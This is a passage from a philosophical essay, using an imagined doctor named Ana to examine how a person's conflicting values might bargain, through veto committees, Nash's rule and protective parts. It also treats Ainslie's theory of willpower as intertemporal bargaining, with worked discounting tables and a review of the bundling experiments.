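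Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the bargaining approach, because there is no privileged way to divide a life into separate decisions. They also note that, under the rule, splitting a sum of money and tossing a coin for all of it can be equally good, although people who want to split it would probably be less happy with the coin. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximizing expected value across the theories.

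### Parts that can block a change

Some agreements work by giving every party a veto. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, imagines a two-member committee that chooses pizza toppings and changes its order only if both members consent. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms, so the committee won't swap either topping for the other.

Ana's original three rankings would put her in this position for every pair of options, because her values don't all rank any pair the same way. If every value has a veto, she stays where she already is, whether that is the research post, the clinic or home. She isn't indifferent, because an indifferent person would switch for a small bonus, while Ana would refuse unless the bonus made the new option at least as good by all three values. Nobody could lead her round the circle that majority voting produced, because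 she would refuse every step.

Her life would then depend on where she started. Two women with her values could live differently because one got a job offer before her father fell ill and the other got it afterwards. An economist who observed only the first might record that she prefers research to caring for her father, even though she would also have refused to give up caring for him to do research if she had started there.

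Wentworth shows that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as those preferences contain no cycles. Each member ranks the options on its own scale, and the committee prefers one option to another only when no member ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. He takes this to support the idea that people consist of many negotiating parts. One reader suggested that a decision may need the consent only of the parts strong enough to block it. If that is right, whether a part has a veto can depend on the situation. Ana's family part might be able to stop her from taking a new job while she is at her father's table, but not while she is in the laboratory.

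### Giving up a veto

Wentworth changed his mind four years later in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), after the researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that parts with vetoes miss changes they would all welcome. His example is again about pizza, but the same could happen to Ana.

| | Value to career | Value to family |
|---|---|---|
| Post in a distant city | 2 | 1 |
| Staying at home with her father | 1 | 3 |
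| Post in her father's town | 3 | 2 |

Ana's career and family parts both prefer the post in her father's town to the one in the distant city. But suppose she can get the local post only after moving home. Career vetoes the move, and once she was there, family would veto the post. So she stays in the distant city. If each part gave up that one veto, she could move home and then take the local post, and both parts would be better off.

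This contract may favour one side. If local posts rarely come up, Ana could spend years at home while her career suffers. *Why Not Subagents?* proposes that each part should give up its veto only with a certain probability, chosen so that the expected time in the disputed option, here staying at home, doesn't change. The only expected effect is then that Ana spends less time in the distant city and more in the local post. According to this argument, parts that can make such contracts have a reason to keep making them until they act on one complete ranking, and Ana would become the kind of person that standard decision theory describes.

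The parts would need similar beliefs about which offers are likely, and something would have to hold them to the contract, because once Ana was at home, family would do better by reclaiming its veto. A critic can also reply that Ana doesn't need a complete ranking to escape the trap. If she can foresee the local post, she can move home to get it while still having no general preference between home and the distant city. The argument also depends on a series of offers, so it is much weaker when a choice can't be undone.

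### Why parts might misreport what they want

Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) gives a related account, treating a person's goals as parts that pursue their own interests with some awareness of their situation. Ngo assumes that the person also has a higher-level goal of making their other goals more systematic, and that the other goals bargain with it over how they will change. Outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position but don't dictate the result. An early goal can therefore keep its influence after more sophisticated goals appear, as Ngo thinks his own childhood goals have. Ana's attachment to Sundays with her father might have survived her medical training in this way.

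Ngo calls these ideas speculative and vague. He asks what could make an agreement between parts binding when nobody outside can enforce it. He suggests that people may keep their earlier commitments partly because they want their later selves to keep the ones they make now.

In 2025 Ngo objected to parts deciding by weighted totals, because these can leave one part with nothing. If every hour is worth the same to each part, a weighted total gives all ten of Ana's hours to whichever part has a slightly larger weight. He also worried that parts could gain by misreporting what they want. In a weighted total, family could exaggerate how much it values each hour. That wouldn't work under Nash's rule, which ignores units, but other distortions would. Suppose guilt convinces Ana, wrongly, that seeing her father for less than four hours a week would be worthless. The rule then maximizes *x*(6 − *x*),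 where *x* is career's hours, so career gets three hours and family gets seven, instead of five each.

Ngo therefore looked for *incentive-compatible* procedures, under which each part does best by being honest. His best-known example is "I cut, you choose". One part divides the hours into two bundles and the other picks one. The divider has a reason to make the bundles equally good by its own standard, because it could be left with either. Ana could also put each part in charge of one type of decision, or choose at random which part's favourite option she takes. With a random choice, a part can't gain by naming a false favourite and may lose. But Ngo notes that if the parts can make deals beforehand, each has a reason to start with an extreme position and demand concessions.

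These procedures may protect parts of a person less well than they protect strangers, because Ana knows what all of her parts want. If family cares mainly about two hours on Sunday afternoon, Ana could divide the time on career's behalf by putting those two hours in one bundle and the other eight in a second. Family would get the bundle it prefers, but career would get most of the time because Ana knew what family wanted.

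Some readers objected that any efficient agreement can be described as maximizing a weighted total, with a coin toss where necessary. Ngo replied that this works only if bargaining is close to ideal. In practice the parts have reason to exaggerate, and a part that gets nothing has reason to break the agreement.

### Protective parts

Kaj Sotala explains why a part might block a change that seems good for the person. He describes a planning part that looks for the best thing to do, and *protectors* that override it when its plans resemble something that once went badly. The planner has no direct access to the protectors' goals, so when a protector intervenes, the person may feel that they are inexplicably failing to act sensibly.

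Sotala's example is Eric, who learned as a child that it was dangerous to disagree with people. One protector makes him agree to whatever others ask. As an adult he agrees to too much, so another protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When this isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised. Eric's behaviour makes some sense if refusing people is as dangerous as he learned it was, even though it looks self-defeating.

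Sotala drew partly on Internal Family Systems, which the therapist Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s. The therapy calls parts that carry painful memories "exiles" and holds that protectors try to keep those memories out of awareness. The therapist helps the client find out what a protector is guarding against, return to the memory behind it, and consider whether the danger still exists. If it doesn't, the protector may stop interfering. Suppose Ana drinks in the evening because that is when she starts to dread her father's death. A fair bargain that let her drink on some evenings would not address the dread, but finding another way to face it might remove her reason for drinking.

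The clinical evidence for Internal Family Systems is thin. In a trial published in 2013, Nancy Shadick and colleagues randomly assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to the therapy or to an education programme. A year after treatment, the therapy group still showed greater improvements in joint pain and depressive symptoms, but not in anxiety or disease activity. Hilary Hodgdon and colleagues later tested the therapy on 17 adults with post-traumatic stress disorder and a history of childhood trauma. Most of those followed up no longer met the criteria for the disorder, but the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have improved anyway. Even strong results would not prove that protectors exist, because clients might benefit simply from revisiting painful memories with a sympathetic therapist.

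Sotala presented his account as a preliminary sketch, and he allows that some unwanted behaviour is only habit, such as checking a phone whenever one is bored because doing so has often been rewarding. This distinction suggests a test for particular cases. If Ana's dread fades and she stops wanting to drink, the drinking was probably protective, but if she still pours a glass at nine o'clock, habit is a better explanation.

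### Whether the parts are really bargainers

A person's parts don't fit bargaining theory well, because the theory assumes a fixed list of parties with stable aims. In the snack experiment, people's hunger that afternoon influenced what they ordered for the following week. If Ana's motives change in strength the same way, the terms she agrees to after lunch may not suit her at nine in the evening.

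The number of parts is also uncertain. Ngo defines a part as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals, so a stricter standard of consistency produces more, smaller parts. Under Nash's basic rule, the number of parts affects the result. If Ana's duty to her father and love of home count as two parts that both want the same hours, they get 6.7 hours between them and career gets 3.3. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by giving each theory a weight, so the result stays the same if a theory splits into two identical copies that share its weight. But this works only if Ana can say how much weight "family" had before it was divided.

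A more basic worry is that describing parts of a person as agents may add nothing. Wentworth's theorem shows that a committee can represent certain preferences, not that a committee produced them. If Ana refuses every exchange between her three options, she could have three values, each with a veto. She could equally have two, one ranking the options R, C, H and the other H, C, R. She could also be a single undivided person who hasn't made up her mind, or who becomes attached to whatever she has.

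The model is more useful when it predicts something that these simpler descriptions don't. If a family veto is keeping Ana at home, arranging excellent care for her father should make her willing to take a job that only family opposed, but it should make little difference if she is just attached to her present situation. There is less reason to think Nash's rule predicts what people do. Bargaining experiments have not consistently supported any of the standard solutions, and some participants settled on an easy division that benefited both sides. Within one person, the rule is better used to check whether a proposed compromise gives one value more than its share.

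### Fair terms without unity

Korsgaard holds that people need to be unified to govern themselves. Sebo disagrees, and compares a person to a society whose citizens have different ideas of a good life but can still govern themselves under fair laws. He argues that people should tolerate inner conflict mainly because they don't know in advance how best to live. Someone who develops different personalities in different situations can try out several ways of life. They also have other interests to fall back on if they lose a job or a friend, and they find it harder to dismiss a point of view that they themselves hold for part of the week.

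Sebo proposes that a person's personalities have a duty to commit to a way of life that is a fair compromise between them. They may manipulate or restrain one another only as far as needed to enforce it. In his example of a person torn between a promotion and a demotion, a fair compromise might be to keep their present job. Their home personality could then take steps to prevent the promotion, but not to force the demotion. Someone who during the day wants to be home by midnight, but at the bar wants to stay out until two, might settle on one o'clock. But if a person can never have one drink without having ten, their other personalities may do everything they can to prevent the first. Whether Ana's morning self may forbid her evening glass therefore depends partly on what usually follows it.

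These compromises are sensible, but they have some of the same problems as bargains over time. If the personality at the bar had wanted to stay out until four, the midpoint would have been two o'clock. Keeping the present job looks neutral because the person already has it, but if they had taken the promotion last year, the same job would look like a victory for one side. Setting fair terms therefore requires judging which demands are reasonable and which starting point is fair, and the personalities may disagree about both.

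A choice that Ana can make only once is a harder test. Suppose her father has about a year to live, the research post won't be offered again, and the clinic is no longer available. If she could find a part-time post near his house that gave each part 70% of what it wanted, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt calculate that Nash's rule would select it as long as neither part had more than about 70% of the weight. If there is no such post, the rule recommends a coin toss, provided that each part's fallback is its worst result. If the fallback is instead what happens when Ana does nothing, the family part gets everything it wanted without a bargain, because the offer lapses and she stays at home.

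Sebo accepts that one side must sometimes lose, in decisions such as whether to marry or whether to move to New York or Texas. He says what matters is that the procedure considers each personality's interests equally. For Ana, this rules out letting the offer lapse by accident, and it gives her a reason to keep what she can of the losing value, perhaps by visiting her father every weekend. But she can't make it up to the losing part by letting it win next time, because neither her father's last year nor the post will come again.

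A coin toss would give both parts an equal chance, which might be enough if Ana thought the two options were equally important. But she may believe that being with her father when he dies matters more than any research post. In that case, a coin toss would be fair to her career part but still the wrong way for her to decide.

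## Self-control as a bargain between successive selves

Ana chooses between the research post and her father only once, but she faces the choice about wine every evening. That conflict is between Ana in the morning and Ana on each of many evenings. These selves can't negotiate, because no two of them exist at the same time. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that they can still reach something like a bargain, and that this bargain is what people call willpower. His theory starts from how people value delayed rewards.

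### How waiting changes what a person prefers

Most people value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, which economists call *discounting*. The standard economic model is *exponential* discounting, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its value for every day of delay. If A is the size of the reward, D is the delay in days and δ is the share of value that survives each day, the reward's present value is

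V = A × δ^D.

Ainslie holds that people and animals naturally discount *hyperbolically* instead:

V = A/(1 + kD),

where k is a constant that is larger for more impatient people. Value then falls steeply at first and more slowly later. If k is 1, waiting one day instead of none halves a reward's value, but waiting eleven days instead of ten takes off only about 8%.

Suppose an evening's drinking is worth 50 units to Ana. Staying sober is worth 100 units, but the benefit comes two days later, perhaps from being better rested when she sees her father. If k is 1, the values change as the evening approaches.

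| Days until the evening | Value of drinking | Value of staying sober |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

Ana prefers sobriety until one day beforehand, when the two options are equal, and after that she prefers to drink. This is a *preference reversal*, a change in which of two options a person prefers, caused by time or circumstances rather than new information about the options. Exponential discounting can't produce one here. If δ is 0.8, sobriety is worth 1.28 times as much as drinking at every date before the evening, and if δ is 0.6, it is always worth 0.72 times as much. In either case, Ana's preference would stay the same as the evening approached.

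Reversals of this kind are well documented. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, reviews experiments in which people and pigeons switched to the smaller reward as it came closer. Some people preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years, but not $50 in four years to $100 in six. Scott-Kakures (2002), reviewing Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*, quotes a similar demonstration with cheques. More than half of a typical audience would rather have $100 now than $200 in three years, but almost everyone prefers $200 in nine years to $100 in six.

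The theory fits the evenings when Ana changes her mind better than the evenings when she drinks against her own current judgment. Scott-Kakures points out that hyperbolic discounting describes an inconsistency between times, whereas akrasia is a conflict at one time. Ainslie answers that Ana's belief that she had better not drink is itself a bargaining move by her long-term interest, one that failed that evening. This is ingenious, but it treats her judgment as a tool for influencing what she does, while philosophers such as Watson would say that her judgment is her view of what is worth doing.

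### Choosing seven evenings at once

Suppose Ana faces the same choice seven times, three days apart, and must either drink on all seven occasions or stay sober on all seven. Ainslie calls this *bundling*. On the first evening, she values the whole series as follows.

| Days from now | Value of drinking | Value of staying sober |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 11.1 |
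| 9 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 18 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| **Total (before rounding)** | **84.2** | **86.4** |

Ana still prefers drinking tonight, by 16.7 units. But the other six evenings are far enough away that she prefers sobriety on each of them, by a total of 18.9 units. So she chooses sobriety for the whole series, even though tonight's temptation is as strong as before. A series of six evenings would have been just long enough for her to choose sobriety, and a series of five would have been too short.

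Under exponential discounting, bundling doesn't change which option is worth more, however many evenings it includes. If δ is 0.6, sobriety is worth 36 tonight and drinking is worth 50, so sobriety is worth 72% as much. That ratio is the same on each later evening, so it is also the same for the totals over all seven, about 45.9 to 63.8.

Distant rewards keep more of their value under hyperbolic discounting than under exponential discounting. Ainslie compares two people who both value a reward of 10 units at 1 unit when it is ten days away. With ten such rewards, arriving at ten-day intervals, the hyperbolic discounter values the series at about 3.08, while the exponential discounter's total never reaches 1.2 however long the series continues. The distant future can therefore outweigh an immediate temptation for the hyperbolic discounter, but it hardly matters to the exponential discounter.

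### Why tonight counts as a precedent

Ana doesn't have to make all seven choices together. She can drink tonight and plan to abstain on the other six evenings, which is worth more to her than either drinking or abstaining on all seven.

| | If she abstains on the later evenings | If she drinks on the later evenings |
|---|---|---|
| She abstains tonight | 86.4 | 67.6 |
| She drinks tonight | 103.1 | 84.2 |

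These payoffs have the structure of a *prisoner's dilemma*. In the standard version, each of two parties does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Ana likewise does better by drinking tonight in either column of her table. But if she reasons this way every evening, she ends up with 84.2 instead of 86.4.

Two people who play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can cooperate because each can punish the other's betrayals. But Friday's Ana can't punish Tuesday's Ana, who no longer exists. Ainslie's solution is that Ana treats tonight as a test case. She can't be certain how she will behave in future, and what she does tonight is among her best evidence. If she drinks, she becomes less confident that she will abstain later, which makes restraint on any one night seem pointless. A *personal rule* is a policy that a person keeps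 because each breach would make them less confident of keeping it later.

In this calculation, abstaining tonight is worthwhile only if it makes Ana much more likely to abstain later. If tonight's choice settled all the later ones, she would compare 86.4 for abstaining every evening with 84.2 for drinking every evening, and abstain. But if a lapse only made later abstinence less likely, it would have to lower her chance of abstaining on each later evening by more than 88 percentage points, because she loses 16.7 units by abstaining tonight and gains only 18.9 by abstaining on all the later evenings. Over thirty evenings, a drop of about 41 points would be enough. Personal rules should therefore work best when they cover a long future and when a single breach would seriously shake the person's confidence.

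In this account, Ana's long-term and short-term interests both influence her at the moment of choice, and she can still think clearly about the wine. Her resolve needs no separate source of strength because the later evenings motivate her. Ainslie thinks this also explains why refusing can be easy. He cites a study of Orthodox Jewish smokers who smoke on other days but never on the Sabbath, and who report that abstaining then takes little effort. Perhaps temptation is less troublesome when a person has no real doubt about what they will do.

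### How rules fail and how they harden

Ana would do best if she could drink tonight without losing confidence, because she would get the 103.1 units in the table. She therefore has an incentive to find a reason why tonight doesn't count, such as New Year's Eve or an unusually bad shift. If the exception really is rare, she can enjoy it safely. But if she allows New Year's Eve, she may also allow her birthday, then her friends' birthdays, and then Saturdays.

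Ainslie thinks rules are easier to keep when they draw a *bright line*, a boundary so clear that the person can't cross it without noticing. "No alcohol" is a bright line, but "not too much food" isn't, since everyone has to eat. He cites studies in which about half of alcoholics eventually stopped drinking while only 5% of overweight dieters achieved long-term weight loss. The contrast fits his theory, but it is weak evidence, because the body also resists weight loss for reasons unrelated to rules.

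Breaking a strict rule against drinking can also do more damage than the drink would otherwise cause. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, describes the sudden loss of control that often follows a single lapse. In an experiment he cites, alcoholic volunteers drank either an alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo. Believing that they had drunk alcohol made them crave more, but the alcohol itself did not. This suggests that some relapses come from what people conclude about themselves, not from the drug's effect on the body. Ainslie compares someone who has broken every promise they can think of to a bankrupt person nobody will lend to. He interprets Alcoholics Anonymous's advice to commit to sobriety one day at a time as a way to start again when trust is low.

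Someone who breaks a rule but still wants to keep it may avoid noticing the lapse, or may give up the rule in one situation to protect it in others. A smoker might decide that they have to smoke after meals. This excuses those cigarettes as exceptions and preserves their confidence about the rest of the day, but makes smoking after meals feel involuntary.

Rules can also fail in the opposite direction. If Ana worries about how she will later interpret drinking a glass of wine at a wedding, she may refuse the wine, then refuse to attend weddings, and eventually regard even wanting to attend as a lapse. Ainslie's (2005) *Précis of Breakdown of Will* lists excessive concern with precedent among the side effects of willpower, along with a reduced ability to enjoy emotional rewards. A rule that Ana adopted to protect something she valued can end up controlling her behavior without authority, because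 she would reject it if she weren't afraid of what breaking it would mean.

### Whether evidence about the future is a reason to act

Michael Bratman objected to the step from prediction to choice. Abstaining tonight may be good evidence that Ana will abstain on Friday, but evidence about an action isn't necessarily a reason to perform it. As Scott-Kakures explains the objection, when Ana looks at what she did yesterday to find out what she will do today, she seems to be predicting her behaviour instead of deliberating about it. And if tonight's choice indicates what she will do later but doesn't cause it, then drinking tonight does her no harm on later evenings.

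People sometimes act to produce good evidence about themselves. In an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, people held a hand in very cold water for longer if they believed tolerating the pain signalled a healthy heart, and for less time if they believed it signalled an unhealthy one. Holding a hand in cold water doesn't make anyone's heart healthier. If Ana's personal rule works the same way, Ainslie has explained her behaviour but not justified it.

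Ainslie argues for the role of precedents with a thought experiment by John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now. She has no reason to refuse the cigarette. If the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today, she has no reason to refuse it either, because it will do no harm. Refusing seems worthwhile only if her future is still in doubt. The same angel would tell Ana which column of her table she is in, and drinking tonight is better in both columns.

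This shows that people treat their choices as precedents, but Bratman could accept that and still think they are making a mistake. Ainslie's stronger reply is that a lapse affects later choices by reducing confidence. If Ana drinks tonight, she will remember it on Friday and expect less of herself. She will then have less to gain by abstaining, because she won't expect to abstain on later evenings. So tonight's choice does help to cause Friday's, by changing what Ana believes on Friday.

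However, Friday's Ana doesn't have to draw that conclusion. She could decide that what she did on Tuesday doesn't determine what she does tonight. Bratman (2005) considers explaining resistance to temptation by the stability of a person's intentions instead, so that a policy can sometimes outweigh how they rank the options at that moment. But an imperfect person can't reasonably ignore their record either. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that people have a responsibility to manage themselves and should take account of the ways they are likely to go wrong, though he accepts that people sometimes use self-prediction to evade responsibility. Ana would be foolish to keep a full wine rack on the assumption that each night's choice will be up to her. Whether a past lapse should lower her confidence depends on what it reveals about her, and Ainslie says less about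 this than his theory needs.

### Protecting a reputation with oneself

In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole credit Ainslie with the idea of precedents but find him unclear about why giving in today should make giving in tomorrow more likely. Their answer is that people don't know how strong their own will is. They may discover it during a craving, but they can't later remember accurately how the craving felt. They do remember what they did, so they judge their willpower by their actions, much as they would judge another person's.

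In the model, a person first decides whether to attempt self-control at all. If they try, they later face a craving and either hold out or give in. Suppose that trying and holding out is worth 10 to Ana after subtracting the discomfort, trying and then giving in is worth 4, and not trying is worth 3. She should always try, since even a late drink is better than an early one. But the immediate pleasure of not trying makes it feel like 6 at the time. If she thinks she is strong-willed with probability *p*, and that a strong-willed person would hold out while a weak-willed one would give in, she tries only if

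10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) ≥ 6,

which requires *p* to be at least one third.

Confidence is therefore valuable to Ana even if she is weak-willed, because without it she won't try. In the simplest version of the model, a strong-willed person never gives in, so if Ana remembers even one lapse, she knows she is weak-willed. Her confidence falls to zero, and she pours a drink as soon as she gets home the next evening. To avoid this, a weak-willed Ana may hold out tonight, as a strong-willed one would.

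This gives Ana a reason to treat a lapse as informative, as Bratman's objection requires. It also has testable consequences. People should control themselves better when they are more likely to remember their lapses, so keeping a diary of drinks should help even though it doesn't physically prevent drinking. Strict outside control may leave people less able to govern themselves later, because behaving well under compulsion teaches them nothing about their willpower.

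Bénabou and Tirole also explain when rules become compulsive. Suppose that even a strong-willed person would sometimes sensibly give in, for example when Ana's host has opened a special bottle. If she can later tell real excuses from invented ones, she may be able to keep a flexible rule. If she can't, she may see any lapse as weakness and refuse the wine even though refusing makes her worse off. This is more likely when her confidence is low. They cite an experiment by Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson which suggests that some people expect to be too strict with themselves. Asked to choose a prize in advance, about a quarter of participants preferred a luxury such as a massage or a gourmet meal to at least as much cash, explaining that they feared they would spend the cash on necessities such as rent.

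Bénabou and Tirole's model depends heavily on forgetting. Ainslie considers this a roundabout way to make self-prediction necessary, because hyperbolic discounters are already uncertain about what they will do. But that uncertainty doesn't by itself make last night's behaviour informative, and Bénabou and Tirole explain why last night's behaviour might be. Their account seems most plausible for someone still learning how they respond to a temptation. It is less plausible for Ana after years of nearly identical evenings, when she can learn hardly anything new about her willpower from one more lapse.

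### Selves who cannot bind each other

Economists in a different tradition study what a person will do if they understand their future temptations perfectly. In 1956 Robert Strotz distinguished three kinds of people whose preferences change over time, as He and Zhou explain in *Who Are I* (2021). The first kind doesn't notice the change and makes a new plan at each moment. The second makes a plan and binds themselves to it in advance. The third can't bind themselves, so they predict what they will do later and choose the best action now given that prediction.

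The third kind of person follows an *intrapersonal equilibrium*, a plan in which each action is best by the person's standards at that time, given that they will follow the plan afterwards. We can find Ana's plan for the seven evenings by working backwards from the last. She will drink on the seventh evening, since 50 is more than 33.3 and no later evening depends on her choice. On the sixth, she knows she will drink on the seventh whatever she does now, so she drinks then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier evening, back to tonight. If Ana knows herself perfectly and can't bind herself, she drinks on all seven evenings and gets 84.2, although she would prefer the 86.4 from abstaining on all of them.

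Self-knowledge can even make a person worse off. Suppose Ana has one bottle of wine that improves with age. It is worth 4 if she opens it this year, 7 next year and 12 the year after, and she counts any future pleasure at half its value. If she doesn't foresee her own impatience, she compares 4 now with half of 12 and waits. Next year, 7 is more than half of 12, so she opens the bottle and gets 7. If she foresees her impatience, she knows she will open it next year at the latest, so she compares 4 now with half of 7, opens it at once and gets 4. Citing a result of this kind by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, He and Zhou conclude that no type is better than the others in every case.

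If the evenings have no known end, Ana can't reason backwards from the last one, and cooperation becomes possible. She could plan to abstain every night and, if she ever lapses, to drink every night from then on. But many other plans are also equilibria, including drinking every night from the start. Bénabou and Tirole note this problem and add that the threat of drinking forever may not be credible, because after a lapse Ana would do better to forgive herself and start again. If she expects to do that, the threat no longer deters her.

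Ainslie accepts that his theory can't predict which outcome a person's incentives will produce, because small changes in how the person interprets a choice can change the result. People may well be this unpredictable, since similar people with similar temptations do end up living very differently. But this makes the theory hard to refute, because it can explain Ana's abstinence and her relapse equally well after the fact.

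### What the bundling experiments found

The main rival to the hyperbolic formula is the *present-bias* or beta-delta model, which the economist David Laibson popularised. An immediate reward keeps its full value A, while a reward delayed by D is worth β × A × δ^D, with β less than 1. The factor β reduces the value of all delayed rewards by the same proportion, and δ discounts them exponentially with delay. Like hyperbolic discounting, the model produces preference reversals, but it is easier to work with.

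Ainslie argues that the present-bias model can't properly explain bundling, but whether it can depends on δ. Suppose β is 0.4. If δ is 1, Ana values tonight's drink at 50 and tonight's sobriety at 40, but if she bundles two evenings, she values sobriety at 80 and drinking at 70. If δ is 0.75, bundling seven evenings gives about 64.5 for drinking and 38.8 for sobriety, and no number of evenings would be enough to make her prefer sobriety. Ainslie replies that people are born impatient and that a δ close to 1 results from learned self-control, so the model assumes part of what it should explain. The reversals between $50 and $100 are better evidence against present bias, because they occurred when neither reward was immediate.

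In 2001 Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling on students. For each student, they found two sums of money such that the student preferred the smaller one today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger when both were ten days further away. They then announced that the same choice would come up five times, at ten-day intervals. Bénabou and Tirole report the share of students who switched to the larger, later sum in each of three conditions:

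| Condition | Share who switched |
|---|---|
| Free to choose differently each time | 33% |
| Also free, but told that the first choice was the best indication of the later ones | 46% |
| Required to make all five choices at once | 84% |

The last result strongly supports the idea that people are more patient when they choose a whole series. It doesn't show that they treat separate choices as precedents, since these students made only one choice. The other two conditions are relevant to that question, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. Some of the 33% may have been inconsistent, because the experimenters had selected sums for which each student had first chosen the smaller reward. Telling students that their first choice predicts the rest may also hint at which choice the experimenters hope to see.

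Later experiments mostly found that bundling choices together increases patience. Rats chose a larger, later amount of sugar water more often when one choice determined the next three trials, which is hard to attribute to human culture or an experimenter's hints. In a study by Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues, smokers became more patient both when they had to choose for a whole series and when the experimenters suggested that their first choice predicted their later ones, but non-smokers did not. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* reports that three of the four bundling experiments it reviewed found the expected effect.

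These studies left another explanation open, because a bundle of five payments is worth more in total than one payment, and people tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, removed this difference by keeping the totals fixed. They asked 252 people online to choose hypothetically between $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, paid in one, three or nine instalments. People were willing to wait longer when there were more instalments. On average, the results were close to what the hyperbolic formula predicted from each person's choices about single payments. The differences from the predictions weren't statistically significant, but the data weren't precise enough to show that they were negligible.

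*Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* found that bundling had a larger effect on how cigarette smokers valued delayed losses than on how they valued delayed gains. If that also holds for alcohol, Ana might do better to think about a month of bad mornings than a month of good ones.

There is good evidence that combining choices makes people more patient, but much weaker evidence that people combine choices by treating each one as a precedent. Some psychologists have proposed that viewing a choice as one of a series can weaken self-control. Someone who expects to choose the healthy breakfast tomorrow may feel free to have the tasty one today. This is compatible with Ainslie's theory, because such a person believes they are in the left-hand column of Ana's table, where later restraint is assured and giving in now is the best option. An experimenter could test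 the theory by asking participants, before they choose, how likely they would be to resist next time if they resisted now, and how likely if they gave in. It predicts that those who report a large difference will be more patient than those who report little or none.

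## How resolutions and binding arrangements keep a commitment in force

Ana can also keep this morning's resolution without treating tonight's drink as a precedent. She can refuse to reconsider it, or she can set a penalty for breaking it, perhaps by giving her sister $100 to keep if she drinks.

### Leaving a settled question closed

Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* explains why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding everything when the time comes. They often lack time to deliberate when they have to act, and they need to coordinate their own plans with each other and with other people's. If Ana intends to visit her father on Saturday, she can book a train, tell him when to expect her and turn down a Friday night shift. These arrangements would be of little use if she reconsidered the visit every hour. Bratman therefore thinks that having an intention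 involves a disposition not to reconsider it unless something relevant changes.

Some changes force a person to reconsider. If Ana learns that she can't reach her father's town on Saturday, she can't rationally go on intending to be there. It is harder to say what she should do when a change, such as an unexpectedly high fare, weakens the plan without ruling it out. Suppose another plan would now be 3 units better for Ana, but the effort of rethinking and rearranging everything would take away 5. If she reconsidered, she would change her mind and end up worse off. She usually can't check this in advance, because checking would itself be reconsidering. Bratman therefore evaluates her habits of reopening or not reopening questions. If they serve her well enough over the long run, it is reasonable for her to follow them, even when a fresh look would have changed her plan.

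J. J. C. Smart accused some utilitarians of "rule-worship" for keeping a useful rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good. Bratman limits his view to cases that aren't obvious, which helps it avoid the same charge. If Ana can plainly see that she would do better to change her plan, even after counting the time and effort of rethinking it, she should reconsider unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgment.

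This exception makes it hard to apply the account to Ana's drinking. At nine o'clock it may seem obvious to her that a glass of wine would be better. She could distrust that judgment because she so often reverses it by breakfast, but the reversal doesn't show which judgment is mistaken.

### The test of later regret

*Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) discusses someone who prefers a general pattern of having one glass of wine at dinner, because a second glass spoils the evening's work. When the second glass is offered, the person prefers to drink it just this once. By default, Bratman favors the earlier one-glass policy, but he thinks a clear present preference would normally override it. The policy was itself based on the person's preferences, so always putting it first would be "policy worship".

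Bratman adds a condition about regret, which Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, divides into two parts: the person will be glad at the end of the plan if they keep the resolution, and will regret breaking it if they don't. Bratman argues that planners normally identify with how they will see things later, so knowing that they will regret following a preference can be a reason to discount it. By this test, Ana should abstain on a contented evening if she will regret drinking the next morning. If she won't mind, the test gives her no reason to abstain.

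Holton's counterexample is Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and vows undying commitment to whichever woman he is with. Everyone involved agrees that he should commit to one of them. But if he is naturally contented, he won't regret either choice, and if he is naturally discontented, he will regret either one. In both cases he fails the test, although it would be rational for him to stick to one commitment. Ana's choice between the research post and her father could be similar. Hinchman's *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (2017) focuses on a narrower kind of regret, in which the person can't understand how they could have trusted their intention. This kind of regret seems closer to Yuri's problem, because he has made his vows worthless.

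The test's result also depends on when the plan ends. If Ana drinks the wine, she may regret it at breakfast, but if she refuses it, she may regret that the following evening. Bratman can also rely on his view, which doesn't depend on timing, that lasting policies speak for a person better than passing desires do.

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), however, Bratman struggles to explain why a past resolution alone should outrank a present evaluation. He suggests that people who govern themselves over time also care about doing so. If Ana cares about this tonight, she has a present reason to keep her resolution and may come to judge that abstaining is better. The same concern would discourage her from switching back and forth between research and her father when neither seems better. This is an improvement because it appeals to something Ana values in the evening as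 well as in the morning. But Bratman accepts that other concerns can outweigh it, so it won't support every resolution.

### Resolutions that block second thoughts

Holton sees resolutions as a defence against later inclinations. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* argues that people keep their resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them, which can take effort. Holton adds that fully reconsidering a resolution means suspending it, and that a suspended resolution rarely survives strong temptation.

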